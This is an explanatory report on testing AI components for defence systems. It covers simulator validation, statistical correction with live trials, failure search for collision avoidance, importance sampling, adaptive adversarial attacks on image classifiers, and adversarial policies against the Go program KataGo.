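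Tests within one simulator can still reveal a weakness to anything the simulator varies. When Camus and colleagues trained classifiers on one kind of ground and tested them on others, accuracy fell by 3.7 points on average. They could not have found the effect of the missing bounces this way, because a simulator without bounces would have left them out of both the training and test images, and the score would probably have stayed high.

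One precaution is to test in a simulator that the developers did not use for training. If the component does much worse there, at least one of the simulators has a problem that matters. Similar scores are weaker evidence, because two simulators can share an error. MOCEM and Salsa, for example, might do so because they come from the same company.

*The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) uses a stricter test, with only measured images, because simulated ones would be too similar to the training data. This test is better wherever measured images exist. When nobody has measured a threat, developers can at least have the simulator's predictions checked against measurements of other threats.

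### Correcting simulated results with live tests

A small number of live tests can show how far a simulator is wrong on average, and testers can subtract that error from a much larger set of simulated results. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, did this for robots that handle objects. They ran some cases both in the simulator and on the real robot, and many more in the simulator alone. If *s* is a simulated result and *y* a real one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, the corrected success rate is

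(1/*N*) Σ *s*<sub>j</sub> + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>i</sub>)

The first term is the average of the *N* simulated runs, and the second is the average difference between reality and simulation in the *n* paired cases.

Suppose a counter-drone system succeeds in 92 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs. The team also flies 20 live cases and simulates each one. The simulator predicts success in 19 of the 20 (95 per cent), but the system succeeds in 17 (85 per cent). The simulator therefore overestimated the success rate by ten points, and the corrected estimate is 92 − 10 = 82 per cent.

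The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the live cases. If the simulator was wrong about only two of the 20, the differences are −1 twice and 0 eighteen times, with a standard deviation of 0.308. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 0.069, and multiplying by 2.093, the usual factor for 20 observations, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 14 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 96 per cent. A million simulated runs would barely change that interval. The interval is only approximate because there are so few disagreements. Badithela and colleagues use a stricter calculation that remains valid for small samples.

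The 20 live results alone would give an estimate of 85 per cent, plus or minus 17 points. Narrowing the margin to 14 points without a simulator would take about 28 live flights, so the simulation has saved the team about eight. That saving is roughly in line with the robot experiments, in which the method saved 20 to 25 per cent of real trials.

The saving depends on the simulator predicting individual cases correctly. It could have reached the same 95 per cent by wrongly predicting success three times and failure once. The corrected estimate would still be 82 per cent, but with four disagreements the interval would be 21 points either way, and the team would do better to ignore the simulator. Badithela and colleagues also describe a case where simulation differed too much from reality to help.

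The ten-point correction covers only threats like those flown, so applying it to a missile that nobody has flown would be a guess. The formula requires the team to pick its live cases at random from the same range of cases as the simulated runs. If all 20 flights used quadcopters, they measure the simulator's error on quadcopters, and its error on a fast fixed-wing drone could be much larger. Missile defence planners rarely pick flights at random, because they often choose them to demonstrate a new capability.

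### Combining levels of fidelity

Fidelity is how accurately a model represents a system and its surroundings. Multi-fidelity testing combines results from several levels of fidelity, such as quick approximate simulations, detailed simulations, laboratory tests with real equipment, and live trials. More detail does not always improve the result. The simulator Salsa took about seven hours to produce 21,600 images at its finest setting and about seven minutes at one ray per square centimetre, but classifiers trained on the two sets did equally well. A coarser setting took about a minute but lowered the classifier's score to 81.5 per cent.

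Testers can link quick simulations, detailed simulations and live trials by repeating the correction at each step. For example, 100,000 quick runs might give a success rate of 94 per cent. In 500 cases run on both simulators, the detailed one might give a rate two points lower, and in 20 live cases the rate might be ten points lower than in the detailed simulation. The estimate is then 94 − 2 − 10 = 82 per cent. Despite the many quick runs, the interval is at least 14 points either way, because the last correction depends on only 20 pairs. The quick runs are more useful for covering many conditions and for finding cases worth testing in a detailed simulation or a flight.

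Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, argue that testers should treat all these results as one body of evidence. This requires recording what each model leaves out and how its results relate to those of the other models. One of the researchers works at DOT&E. The article proposes the approach but does not measure how much testing it would save.

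It does identify a practical obstacle, which is that the evidence belongs to different organisations. Developers often treat their test data as proprietary, while the military has sensitive recordings that it cannot share with them. Seif and colleagues suggest that developers share summaries of where a component fails. Their example is a system that finds people and vehicles in drone video. A map of its errors showed that most were near the edges of the picture. An overall score would have hidden this pattern, which a government tester could use to plan flights in which targets enter from the side.

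### Combat as validation data

Real engagements provide the only measurements of some threats. Engineers can feed the recorded flight paths, weather and sensor settings into a simulator and check whether it reproduces the signals the radar received and the component's output. DOT&E says THAAD and forward-based radars took part in defending Israel against Iranian and Houthi missiles, and that Patriot showed some capability against an Iranian salvo at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. Raids like these could help engineers check models of large attacks, which few flight tests have included.

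Combat data are harder to use than test data. An enemy missile carries no instruments for the defender, so engineers may not know its exact path or which of several objects was the warhead. The opponent also chooses what to fire, so the engagements are not a random sample, and engineers cannot use them to correct a simulated success rate as they did with the 20 flights.

Engineers can also adjust a simulator until it reproduces a past battle, but the match is then weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. They should use some engagements to adjust it, hold back others for testing, and record its predictions for those before anyone compares them with what happened. Camus and colleagues did something similar in 2025 with a second set of radar measurements. The team that produced the simulated images and trained the classifiers never saw the test data, and it obtained similar results, although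 the article gives no numbers.

The cheapest way to start validating a Patriot model would probably be to give DOT&E access to the Army's records of Patriot in Ukraine, since those missiles have already flown.

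## Searching a simulator for likely failures

A covering design works for a short list of settings that stay fixed during a run. Collision avoidance is harder to test this way because the danger comes from a sequence of events. If a simulated pilot chooses one of ten manoeuvres each second for 50 seconds, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible encounters, and picking them at random wastes most of the runs. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. At most distances and speeds nothing dramatic happens, and sudden braking by the car in front causes a crash only near the edge of safe operation.

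Search software applies sequential design to these sequences of events, using earlier results to guide later runs. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists automated outlier search among its methods, but most published evidence comes from aircraft and cars.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure or the chance of failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem using a simulator, a set of disturbances and a definition of failure. Disturbances are anything that can vary between runs, such as gusts, sensor noise or other pilots' actions. Each run has a sequence of disturbances, *x*, and a probability model *p*(*x*) specifies how likely that sequence is. The definition of failure must be exact enough for software to check.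 For airliners, a common one is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

Falsification looks for any *x* that makes the system fail. It suits early development, when engineers want faults to fix, but many of the failures it finds are ones that no design could prevent. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that an oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment. Most-likely-failure analysis therefore looks for the failing sequence with the highest *p*(*x*). Failure probability estimation adds up the probability of every failing sequence to get *P*<sub>fail</sub>, the chance that a random run fails. A decision to approve a system needs *P*<sub>fail</sub>, because a single failure, however likely, does not show how often the system fails overall.

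The best search method depends on how much of the simulator the team can control. Optimisation methods need only a score for how close each run came to failure. Path-planning methods build each run step by step and can reuse the beginnings of earlier runs, but they usually need access to the simulator's internal state. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This method handles long runs better, but it can need a great many of them, and training can be unstable.

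### How adaptive stress testing works

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) used reinforcement learning to look for the most likely near misses of ACAS X. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or level off when a collision looks 20 to 40 seconds away.

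ACAS X's designers computed its decisions by optimisation, using a probabilistic model of encounters, so it is not strictly a learned component. However, the researchers received it as a compiled program whose internal workings they could not see, so they had to test it as they would a large neural network. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, researchers have since used adaptive stress testing on self-driving software, and this kind of search may suit organisations that do not want to reveal how their system works.

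The search tries to earn the highest total reward, which has three parts:

- *R*<sub>E</sub>, a fixed reward, if the run ends in a near miss
- −*d*, where *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft, if it ends without one
- log *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>) at each earlier step, where *x*<sub>t</sub> is the disturbance at time *t* and *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the simulation

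Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in a near miss, the most probable one scores highest. Suppose *R*<sub>E</sub> is zero and *d* is in feet. A near miss with a probability of one in a million scores −13.8, and one with a probability of one in a billion scores −20.7. An ordinary run with a probability of one in a hundred, in which the aircraft pass 2,000 feet apart, scores about −2,005. The team has to set *R*<sub>E</sub> high enough that even a very improbable failure scores better than a run that narrowly avoids one.

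The first version of the reward gave minus infinity to every run without a near miss, so a gap of 600 feet scored the same as a gap of five miles. The search was therefore little better than random sampling. Lee and colleagues added the distance term to fix this.

Every run starts with the aircraft at the same positions, speeds and headings. At each one-second step, the software picks a seed, a number that fixes the simulator's random choices and therefore what the pilots do next. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that choosing seeds is easier than explicitly controlling everything in the sensor, aircraft and pilot models.

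The software stores the seeds it has tried as a branching tree. At each branch it may add a new seed, and it then follows the seed with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(log *N* / *n*)

*Q* is the average reward from that point on in earlier runs that used the seed, *N* is the number of visits to the branch, and *n* is the number of times the software has tried the seed. The second term is larger for seeds with few trials, which keeps the search from settling too early on one seed. The constant *c* sets the weight of this term. The software can add a new seed to a branch only while the branch has fewer than 0.5 × *N*<sup>0.85</sup> seeds. After 2,000 runs, it has therefore tried about 320 opening moves and spent the remaining runs following up the better ones.

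When a run reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, the software adds that point and finishes the run with random seeds. It then updates *Q* for every seed it followed in the tree. When the search ends, it returns the best run found as a list of seeds that can replay the run exactly.

### What the search found in ACAS X

The table gives the main results from Lee and colleagues. For two aircraft, the starting situations came from a statistical model of US radar data. For three, the researchers spaced the aircraft around a circle and pointed them all at the centre.

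| Search for | Starting situations | Runs for each | Situations with a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X failures, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| ACAS X failures, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X failures that TCAS avoids | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| TCAS failures that ACAS X avoids | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

The 18 per cent in the first row is not a failure rate, because the choice of starting situations and the search itself both favoured near misses. The search found no near misses in the other 82 situations, but it may have missed some. Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure a team can be that a system is safe after such a search finds nothing.

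The last two rows come from a differential search, which runs both systems side by side with the same seeds and gives the most reward when one has a near miss and the other does not. The software kept the ten best runs from each situation. These included 28 ACAS X failures and 39 TCAS failures. The researchers describe this as 39 per cent more for TCAS, but the number of situations is a better measure because ten runs from the same start can be variations on one failure.

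In a random simulation of 75 million encounters, the probability of a near miss was 0.044 per cent with TCAS and 0.036 per cent with ACAS X. This is the evidence for how much safer ACAS X is, which neither count can provide. The differential search is more useful for finding where ACAS X is weaker than TCAS. ACAS X advises pilots later than TCAS does to avoid needless alerts, and this sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

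The researchers also compared the tree search with random sampling, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near misses when given more time, while random sampling found none at any time limit they tried. This is good evidence that guiding the search helps, but random sampling is a weak baseline. The researchers did not compare the tree search with importance sampling, which also concentrates on dangerous cases.

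### Importance sampling

Plain Monte Carlo simulation estimates *P*<sub>fail</sub> by drawing *N* runs at random from *p* and calculating the share that fail. Its relative error is about 1/√(*N* × *P*<sub>fail</sub>). *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* shows that estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 1 per cent takes 10 billion runs.

Importance sampling draws the runs from a different distribution *q*, called the proposal, which makes failures more common. It then gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

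*P*<sub>fail</sub> ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) / *q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), summed over the runs that fail

If a failing sequence is a thousand times more common under *q* than in reality, each occurrence counts for a thousandth.

Suppose a delivery drone is landing on a rooftop pad, and *z* describes the sideways gust at touchdown, with positive values for gusts from the right. Engineers model *z* as a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). In the simulator, the drone hits a railing whenever *z* is above 4. The probability of this is 0.0000317, or about 1 in 32,000.

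With 10,000 plain Monte Carlo runs, the chance of seeing no failures is 73 per cent, which would give an estimated failure rate of zero. A single failure would give an estimate of 1 in 10,000, three times the true rate.

The team could instead draw 10,000 gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4, so that about half the runs fail. Each gust then has weight *e*<sup>8−4*z*</sup>, so a failure at *z* = 4.5 counts as 0.000045 of a failure. The estimate has a standard error of about 2 per cent. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 70 million runs to reach the same precision.

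The team knew where to centre the proposal only because the example has one disturbance and a known limit. With a real simulator, they could find a good centre using the cross-entropy method. They would draw runs from *p*, select the 10% that came closest to failure, and move the centre of the proposal to the average of those runs' disturbances. They would then repeat this with runs drawn from the new proposal, weighting each run by *p*/*q* to keep the proposal near the more likely failures. Once at least 10% of the runs failed, they would use all the failures to set the final centre.

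In the drone example, the centre moves from 0 to about 1.76, then 3.32 and finally 4.23, which gives practically the same accuracy as 4. According to the lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), the method minimises the difference between the proposal and the ideal distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The ideal proposal would contain only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in reality:

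*q*\*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *P*<sub>fail</sub> if *x* fails, and 0 otherwise

Every weight would then equal *P*<sub>fail</sub>, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this proposal directly, because its formula contains the probability the team wants to estimate.

### How a bad proposal gives a confident wrong answer

Suppose there is also a chimney next to the pad, and the drone hits it in any gust from the left with *z* below −3.5. Such a gust has a probability of 0.000233, which raises the true chance of failure to 0.000264. A team that knows only about the railing, and centres its proposal on 4, will still get an estimate of about 0.0000317 with a standard error of 2 per cent, although the true figure is more than eight times as high.

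The team will not discover the mistake by repeating the calculation, because every repeat it could practically run would give the same wrong answer. Under its proposal, the chance that a run has a gust strong enough to hit the chimney is about 3 in 100 trillion. Importance sampling is unbiased as long as *q* gives some probability to every failure, and this proposal does. But the average over all possible repeats is correct only because a very small fraction of them would include a chimney failure with a weight in the billions.

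Corso and colleagues name large weights as a sign of a poor proposal, but that sign is absent here because every failure the team finds has a weight below 0.00034. A better check is to add plain Monte Carlo runs. A set of 10,000 would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one chimney failure. Their survey also mentions a suggestion to combine the two kinds of estimate. The team can also draw a tenth of all runs from *p*, which prevents any weight from exceeding 10.

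The cross-entropy method can go wrong in a similar way if its proposal has only one peak. In this example, the proposal would probably move towards the chimney and miss the railing failures, because gusts strong enough to cause failures at the chimney are more common. Railing failures are 12 per cent of the total, so the error would be much smaller, but an engineer reading the results would not learn that the railing was a hazard.

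### Sampling varied failures with generative models

Adaptive stress testing can also give a narrow picture because it looks for the single most likely run that ends in failure. That run may belong to one type of failure while another type is more common overall, because many moderately likely runs lead to it. To see how often each type occurs, the team needs to sample from the whole distribution of failures, which is the ideal proposal *q*\*.

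Recent work tries to learn this distribution with diffusion models, neural networks that turn random noise into new examples resembling their training data. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model to generate sequences of disturbances. The simulator runs each sequence and scores how close the system came to failure. The next round of training uses the worst sequences so far, so the generated disturbances move towards failure over successive rounds. Unlike a proposal with one peak, a diffusion model can represent several separate groups of failures.

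*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares this approach with the cross-entropy method on simulated traffic. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures from two regions and too many from a region between them, where failures were rare. The diffusion model matched the true distribution better. It scored 0.89 on density, which measures how well the generated failures fall where true ones are common, while the cross-entropy method scored 0.64. The diffusion model also produced a higher share of failures in every scenario but one.

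However, the comparison used failures from plain Monte Carlo runs to represent the true distribution, so it covered only failures common enough to find that way. It is weaker evidence about one-in-a-million failures, for which there would be no reference sample. A diffusion model also does not readily provide *q*(*x*), so a team that wants a failure probability needs another way to calculate the weights.

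The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) brings these methods together. It also covers reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system could reach, and runtime monitoring, which checks a system while it is in use. The e-book is due out in November 2026, and a free PDF is already available.

### Checking the failures

A good search can produce hundreds of failures, and engineers have to decide which ones deserve attention. They should first replay each one, which is easy with the list of seeds as long as the system and the simulator stay the same. After a repair, the system may respond differently, and the same seeds can then lead to different disturbances, so the team should also save the disturbances themselves.

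The next check is whether the failure could physically happen. Search software has no information about how pilots or drivers behave beyond what *p*(*x*) and the simulator contain. Lee and colleagues found near misses in which a pilot flew hard in the opposite direction to the advice before obeying it, and one in which it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. The reward does not include the probability of the starting situation, so a run can score well even if its start is very unlikely. Developers can exclude some unrealistic cases by penalising them in the search, as researchers have done to make simulated drivers obey traffic laws.

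The simulator itself may also cause a failure. Some near misses in the ACAS X study happened because an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another. Real pilots receive a warning about nearby traffic before any advice to manoeuvre, but the simulator did not model the warning's effect, so it exaggerated the chance of such mistakes. A simulator's time steps can also cause errors. Two airliners flying towards each other, each at 450 knots, get about 1,500 feet closer every second. If a simulator checks their positions only once a second, they can pass through the near-miss zone between two checks. Rerunning a failure with smaller time steps, or in a second simulator, can show whether it depends on details like these.

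The last step is to group failures by cause, which shows how many separate problems need fixing. Lee and colleagues did this by hand and found that few near misses had a single cause. In a typical case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time to recover.

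The most useful group of near misses came from the three-aircraft encounters. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In these near misses, all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it, so the search had found a real fault without being directed to it.

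Other groups of failures may not be worth fixing. The designers could have made ACAS X step in earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, but they had to weigh the very rare accidents this might prevent against the frequent nuisance of more needless alerts for pilots.

### What the disturbance model leaves out

The search can combine only the disturbances that the simulator includes. In the ACAS X study, the search controlled how the pilots flew except when they were following advice. The sensors had no noise and every pilot obeyed perfectly after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a near miss caused by a faulty altimeter or by a pilot who ignored the advice. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, applied methods from the new textbook to two aircraft on a collision course, where rare failures come from errors in what the aircraft observe. Adding such errors to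 a simulator lets the search find more kinds of failure but also gives it more combinations to try.

The most likely failure and the failure probability also depend on the assumed distribution. If the gusts at the rooftop pad vary 20 per cent more than the engineers assumed, the drone will hit the railing about 14 times as often as they calculated. The 2 per cent standard error covers only the randomness of the sampling, not errors in the wind model. The ranking of failures can change too. With the original wind model, the drone is most likely to fail by hitting the chimney. If the average gust is instead half a standard deviation from the right, it is more likely to hit the railing.

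A team can repeat the analysis with several plausible distributions and report the range of answers. This helps with weather and ordinary traffic, which have records, but an opponent who learns how a system behaves does not draw actions from any fixed distribution. When no *p*(*x*) is believable, Corso and colleagues describe measures of how well the tests cover the space of possible disturbances. One of them, dispersion, is the radius of the largest region that contains no test. It is hard to calculate when there are many disturbances, and it cannot measure gaps outside the space the team has defined.

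Another option is to search for failures within physical limits, ignoring *p*(*x*), and then find the probability of each one under the wind model. If the drone hits the chimney in a gust that is almost impossible under that model, somebody should check the wind records for that roof before dismissing the failure.

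## Testing against an opponent that adapts

An attacker can choose the attacks a defence handles worst, so a test that draws its cases from a fixed distribution can badly underestimate the risk.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Let *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) be 1 if the component *f* gives the wrong label for input *x*, and 0 if it gives the right one. The average risk is the share of errors on inputs from a fixed distribution *p*:

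*R*<sub>avg</sub>(*f*) = E<sub>(*x*,*y*)~*p*</sub> [*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

The worst-case risk allows an attacker to replace each input with any other in a set *A*(*x*), which contains every version of *x* that the attacker could produce without changing the correct label:

*R*<sub>worst</sub>(*f*) = E<sub>(*x*,*y*)~*p*</sub> [max<sub>*x*′∈*A*(*x*)</sub> *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*)]

Suppose an attacker can paint a drone in any of ten colour schemes, and each scheme independently makes a classifier fail on 5 per cent of camera views. Testing with randomly chosen schemes would give an average failure rate of 5 per cent. If the attacker could pick the best scheme for each view, the classifier would fail on 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent, of views.

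A drone cannot change its paint in flight, so this attacker has to choose one scheme *a* and keep it. The maximum then moves outside the average:

*R*<sub>commit</sub>(*f*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> E<sub>(*x*,*y*)~*p*</sub> [*L*(*f*(*a*(*x*)), *y*)]

In the example this is still 5 per cent, because no scheme is better than the others. If one of the ten worked on half of all views, this figure would be 50 per cent, but testing with random schemes would give 9.5 per cent. A tester has to decide which of these quantities fits the attacker before running the test.

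A small disturbance chosen by an attacker can do more damage than a large random one. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) added artificial snow to photographs. When software chose the strength and direction of the flakes to mislead the classifier, light snow exposed more weaknesses than heavy random snow, so a tester who only made the random snow heavier would have missed them.

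### Describing the attacker

In a simulation, a threat model describes a weapon, but in security research it describes the attacker and determines what goes into *A*(*x*). The table shows a security threat model for the airport classifier.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What counts as success | The classifier labels a drone a bird until it is within 500 metres |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the component | The sales brochure, or the full design |
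| Access | What the attacker can try out | Nothing, a purchased copy, or the live system |
| Budget | Limits on money, time, attempts and physical changes | Three drones that can still fly, and one month |

With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the component, including its learned parameters. With grey-box access, the attacker can run a copy on any input but cannot see inside it. With black-box access, the attacker has less, often only the final labels. A defence may fail at one level and hold at another. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences against black-box attackers of varying strength because earlier studies had mostly assumed white-box access.

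The defender can also control access. The National Academies study for the Air Force calls limiting access the first line of defence, and warns that someone who can only send inputs to a model may still learn about its training data and its limitations. Nobody can test a claim that a classifier is "robust to attack" until all four parts are specified.

### Thirteen defences that failed

Most of the evidence about testing against attackers comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Developers have proposed hundreds of defences against these, and at first they tested them with fixed attacks written before the defence existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified, by an attacker who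 uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got past every one. Most were no better than an undefended classifier.

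Almost all the developers had tried their own adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had set their attack software to maximise a quantity that poorly predicted whether the classifier would make a mistake. A defence can also disrupt the gradient, the calculation that shows which small changes to an input would increase the classifier's error. Standard attack software then searches in the wrong direction and misses errors that are still there.

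Tramèr and colleagues' result is strong evidence that a developer's own test is not enough. They chose the thirteen defences before they knew the outcomes, and the developers of all but one acknowledged that the attacks worked. The result does not prove that every defence fails, because they picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas.

### Rules for evaluators

Several rules follow from these failures:

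- Freeze the defence before attacking it. If the developers change it afterwards, the evaluator needs a new attack that takes the change into account.
- Attack the whole component as it will run, including any step that cleans up the input. Tramèr and colleagues also advise looking for the one or two parts on which a complicated defence depends.
- Start with a simple attack and fit it to this defence. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this work.
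- Count an input as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 30 per cent of images, with no overlap, the classifier scores 70 per cent against each but only 40 per cent against an attacker who can use both.
- If the defence makes random choices, average over many of them, so that one lucky draw does not decide the result.
- Increase the attacker's budget until the attack always succeeds. An attacker who may replace the entire image must be able to win, so if the attack still fails at that point, it is faulty.

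The last check takes little effort and can show that a test is worthless. The developers of AI-Guardian, a published defence, reported that attacks succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time, even with changes twice as large as the full range of pixel values. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes a new attack that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on each of 100 retrained copies, with changes limited to a quarter of that range.

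A failed attack shows only that this team, with the access and time it had, did not find an attack that works. The evaluator should therefore report the team, its access and its time along with the result.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack. The main public leaderboard, RobustBench, measures it with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 classifiers on RobustBench's best-known list, which uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. On that list, the attacker may change each of a pixel's colour values by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3 per cent.

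*Auto-ART* (2026) reports robust accuracies from 43.21 to 70.69 per cent for ten classifiers chosen to span that list. Even the best of the ten gets about three in ten attacked images wrong, on an easy task with only ten possible answers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, the usual limit is 4 steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes one classifier whose accuracy falls from 75.3 per cent on ordinary images to 38.8 under AutoAttack, and another whose accuracy falls from 75.0 to 53.6. Stronger classifiers may exist for both tasks.

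These scores are upper limits on true robust accuracy, because AutoAttack is the same for every defence and an attacker who studied a particular defence might lower its score further. They also measure resistance to tiny changes to every pixel, which a drone's operator has no way to make. They are useful here mainly because years of work have produced only partial protection even on a problem this narrow, where the attacker's options are exactly defined and anybody can repeat the test.

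### Attack types absent from training

The standard way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, in which developers attack it during training and teach it the correct answers. However, an attacker may use a type of change that the developers did not include in training, which is the same problem a new threat family poses.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks in this way on photographs of 100 kinds of object, then tested them on attack types that had played no part in their training. For each attack type *A*, they used six strengths, ε<sub>1</sub> to ε<sub>6</sub>, and calculated

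UAR(*A*) = 100 × Σ Acc(*A*, ε<sub>k</sub>) / Σ ATA(*A*, ε<sub>k</sub>)

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack. ATA is the best accuracy a standard network reached after training on that attack. A score of 100 therefore means that the network does as well as one trained on the attack, though it may still misclassify some images.

The table shows networks trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The last column gives their average score against six other types of attack: fog, snow, warping, compression patterns, a textured overlay and one with a different limit on pixel changes.

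| Strength of attack in training | Accuracy without attack | Score on the trained type | Mean score on six other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on one type tripled the mean score on the others from 14 to 42, but the score on the trained type was 72. Increasing the strength from 4 to 16 raised the score on the trained type by 17 points and lowered the mean on the others by about five. A developer who reported only the trained type would have presented this as progress. Training against attacks with a limit on the total change to the image worked better, but its best mean was still only 50.7.

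The strength of the test attack also affects the result. One network appeared to resist slight warping but failed when the warping was stronger. A tester who had tried only slight warping would have concluded that the network's protection carried over to warping in general.

The six held-out types were new to the networks, but later developers have been able to read about them since 2019. However, more recent work supports the same conclusion. *Auto-ART* reports that testing under several kinds of limit exposes worst-case failures that testing under a single kind misses.

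### Weak players that beat a superhuman Go program

Unlike a classifier, a component that assigns weapons or steers an aircraft makes a series of decisions, and an opponent can respond to each. The clearest experiments on such components use the board game Go, where the best programs have been far stronger than any human for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. They trained an opponent with grey-box access to KataGo's network by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves.

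The researchers' first opponent was trained with 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games of a new match.

The researchers then trained another opponent against the repaired program. It found an unrelated weakness. KataGo misjudged large rings of its own stones and let the opponent capture them. This opponent won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of look-ahead per move, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best humans. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour for each move on a powerful home computer. Training the opponent took 14 per cent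 as much computing as training KataGo.

Both opponents are poor players who lose to human amateurs. A tester who looked for weaknesses by matching KataGo against ever stronger players would probably have missed this one, as did the many enthusiasts and professionals who had used the program since 2019. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of a lost game, so its estimates would not have alerted a tester either.

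KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own by training new opponents against all three. Their first defence was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for a way to win and the program then learned to stop it. Their second used a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the original kind caused the weakness.

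| Defence | Look-ahead steps per move | New opponent's win rate | Opponent's computing as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

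The last percentage is high because the transformer had little training and the opponent's total includes the computing used to train the older attacker it started from. The additional training took less computing than training the transformer did.

The defences worked against the attacks they were built for. In each of the nine rounds, the program soon beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95 per cent of games. The defences also made new attacks harder. The opponent with the 81 per cent win rate won only 4 per cent of games when the program looked 4,096 steps ahead. But the program had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, and a human who knows the trick can easily deal with all of them.

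Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. Testers can only put an upper limit on this, because someone may later find a method that needs less. The measure is still more informative than a passing result, because a buyer learns how much computation an attack would take.

Later experiments found the same pattern in other settings. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) removed options from programs that had learned simple card games by playing against themselves. Removing well-chosen options had 2.2 to 4.8 times the effect of removing random ones, and the ratio was highest in the most complex game.

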